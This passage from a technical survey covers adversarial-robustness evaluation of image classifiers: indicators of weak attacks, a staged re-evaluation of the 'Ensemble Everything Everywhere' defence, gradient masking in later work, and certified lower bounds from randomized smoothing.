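Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. The original attacks left accuracies between 32% and 95%, and the recommended repairs lowered them to between 0% and 9%. One of the simplest repairs was to increase the number of PGD steps in an attack on an ensemble of networks. The original attack used only ten steps, and the fourth indicator fired on every image. Using 100 steps lowered accuracy from 48% to 0%. No indicator fired for an ordinary network with 0% accuracy under attack or for an adversarially trained one with 48%.

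Most of these evaluations were already known to be wrong, so the test shows that the indicators can find errors but gives little evidence about false alarms. In a second test, Pintor and colleagues took ten images for each of six recent networks, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard, and ran APGD without a limit. The sixth indicator fired on all six networks, and they judged all six evaluations unreliable, which raises the question of false alarms.

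That judgement seems too harsh for at least one of these networks. The unlimited attack failed on three or four of ten images for a network that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra unlabelled images. Ma and colleagues later attacked what appears to be the same network. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 59.56%, and replacing two of AutoAttack's attacks with versions of margin decomposition lowered this only to 59.53%. Unlimited PGD always succeeded against Adv-Interp, yet that network's measured robustness was still far too high. An attack's behaviour far from an image is a poor guide to how well it searches the small box around that image.

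Pintor and colleagues themselves warn that a stronger attack may succeed even when no indicator fires.

### Re-evaluating "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

A defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" seemed to have unusually good evidence in its favour. It combines three ideas. First, it makes several copies of the image at different resolutions and adds noise to them. Second, it takes a set of logits from each of several layers of the network instead of only the last. Third, it combines these sets with an operation called CrossMax, which works as follows:

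1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
2. Subtract from each class's scores the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. For each class, output the third-highest of the remaining scores.

A single overconfident layer therefore cannot determine the network's output. The developers claimed that, without adversarial training, the defence reached robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255. Tests with AutoAttack gave high figures. The developers also started from a blank image and optimised it to look like a cat to the network, with no limit on how much the image could change. Cat-like features appeared, which suggested that attackers could follow the gradients.

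Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the official code and measured accuracies of 61.8% and 47.9% under AutoAttack. They then plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the random choices fixed. They also ran the test that replaces the final layer so that adversarial examples must exist, and the original attack found them only 60% of the time.

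They strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging and a margin-type loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-10, replacing CrossMax brought the largest single drop, 21.4 points. Zhang and colleagues computed the adversarial images on a version of the network that averages the layers' logits, then tested those images on the real defence. The replacement probably helps the attack because CrossMax outputs only one layer's score for each class and can switch layers abruptly, whereas an average uses every layer and changes smoothly.

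The drops depend on the order of the changes, so they only roughly show how much each one matters. APGD with the plain average and 100 random draws per step lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 16.4% in 100 steps. Using a larger perturbation limit at the start and 1,000 steps lowered it to 13.8%. Combining both attacks left 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The gains came from better gradients and more steps, and none of the listed changes added random restarts.

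Because the defence is random, Zhang and colleagues ran every evaluation ten times and reported the average, which avoids counting chance errors from the worst run. They used only 100 images, so an accuracy near 11% has an error of about three percentage points from sampling alone. The larger networks behind the developers' highest claims were not public, so outsiders could not test them directly.

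The first version of the re-evaluation also contained an error. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the changes could grow to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the original defence.

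Zhang and colleagues' adapted attack used only existing techniques and succeeded on more than 85% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 52% for AutoAttack. They also conclude that gradients that look meaningful to people are not reliable evidence of robustness.

### Similar cases from 2025 and 2026

*Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One compression model, Hyperprior, looked surprisingly robust. To find out why, the paper reran the attack with random noise in place of the model's gradient. The attack did about as well as before, so the real gradient had helped no more than noise would. This test detects useless gradients directly and takes little compute, but it would not detect gradients that consistently lead the wrong way, because those might do worse than noise, or better than noise without leading to the strongest attack.

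The same paper argues that if a model consistently fails at large ε, its robustness at small ε is more likely to be genuine. The four networks with imbalanced gradients, which unlimited PGD always fooled, are counterexamples, at least for a very large ε.

The survey *Auto-ART* reports that established methods can also mask gradients. It cites Li and colleagues, who found that some training settings cause TRADES to do so, which leads evaluators to overestimate its robustness. The survey adds that no single procedure yet handles deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems together.

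The problem also appears in privacy research. A model inversion attack is an attempt to reconstruct a network's training images from the network itself, often by following gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that developers of privacy defences changed these gradients but kept testing with fixed attacks and settings. Simple adaptations of the attacks recovered substantially more information about the training images. The paper also criticises the habit of judging reconstructions with a single network's features, because this can also hide leaks.

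### Lower bounds from certificates

A certificate avoids the question of whether an attack was good enough, because it is a proof about every allowed change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* gives one for the majority-vote defence described above. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let $p_A$ be the probability, above one half, that a noisy copy of the image receives the leading class A. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the majority vote cannot change under any alteration whose Euclidean length is less than

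$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64. The certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and certifies to at least that distance.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If the two are 40% and 45%, masking can account for at most five points of the accuracy under attack. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) uses this gap to judge attacks on smoothed networks. With one noisy copy of the input per gradient, its attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the underlying network. More copies made it stronger and narrowed the gap, with no noticeable gain beyond 128.

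Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the certification method estimates it from random samples, with a small chance of error. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, or almost 42 hours for 10,000 images. An image that the method fails to certify may still have no adversarial example.

The radius is also small compared with the usual $\ell_\infty$ box. At ε = 8/255, a CIFAR-10 image can change by a Euclidean distance of up to 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the radius would cover the whole box only if the classifier gave the same class to more than 99.97% of the noisy copies.

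In randomized smoothing, adding more noise extends the certified radius but makes the images harder to classify. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) reports that the settings that give high certified robustness are very different from those that defeat black-box attacks while preserving accuracy. A developer may therefore have to choose between a defence that works well against known attacks and one with a useful proof of robustness.
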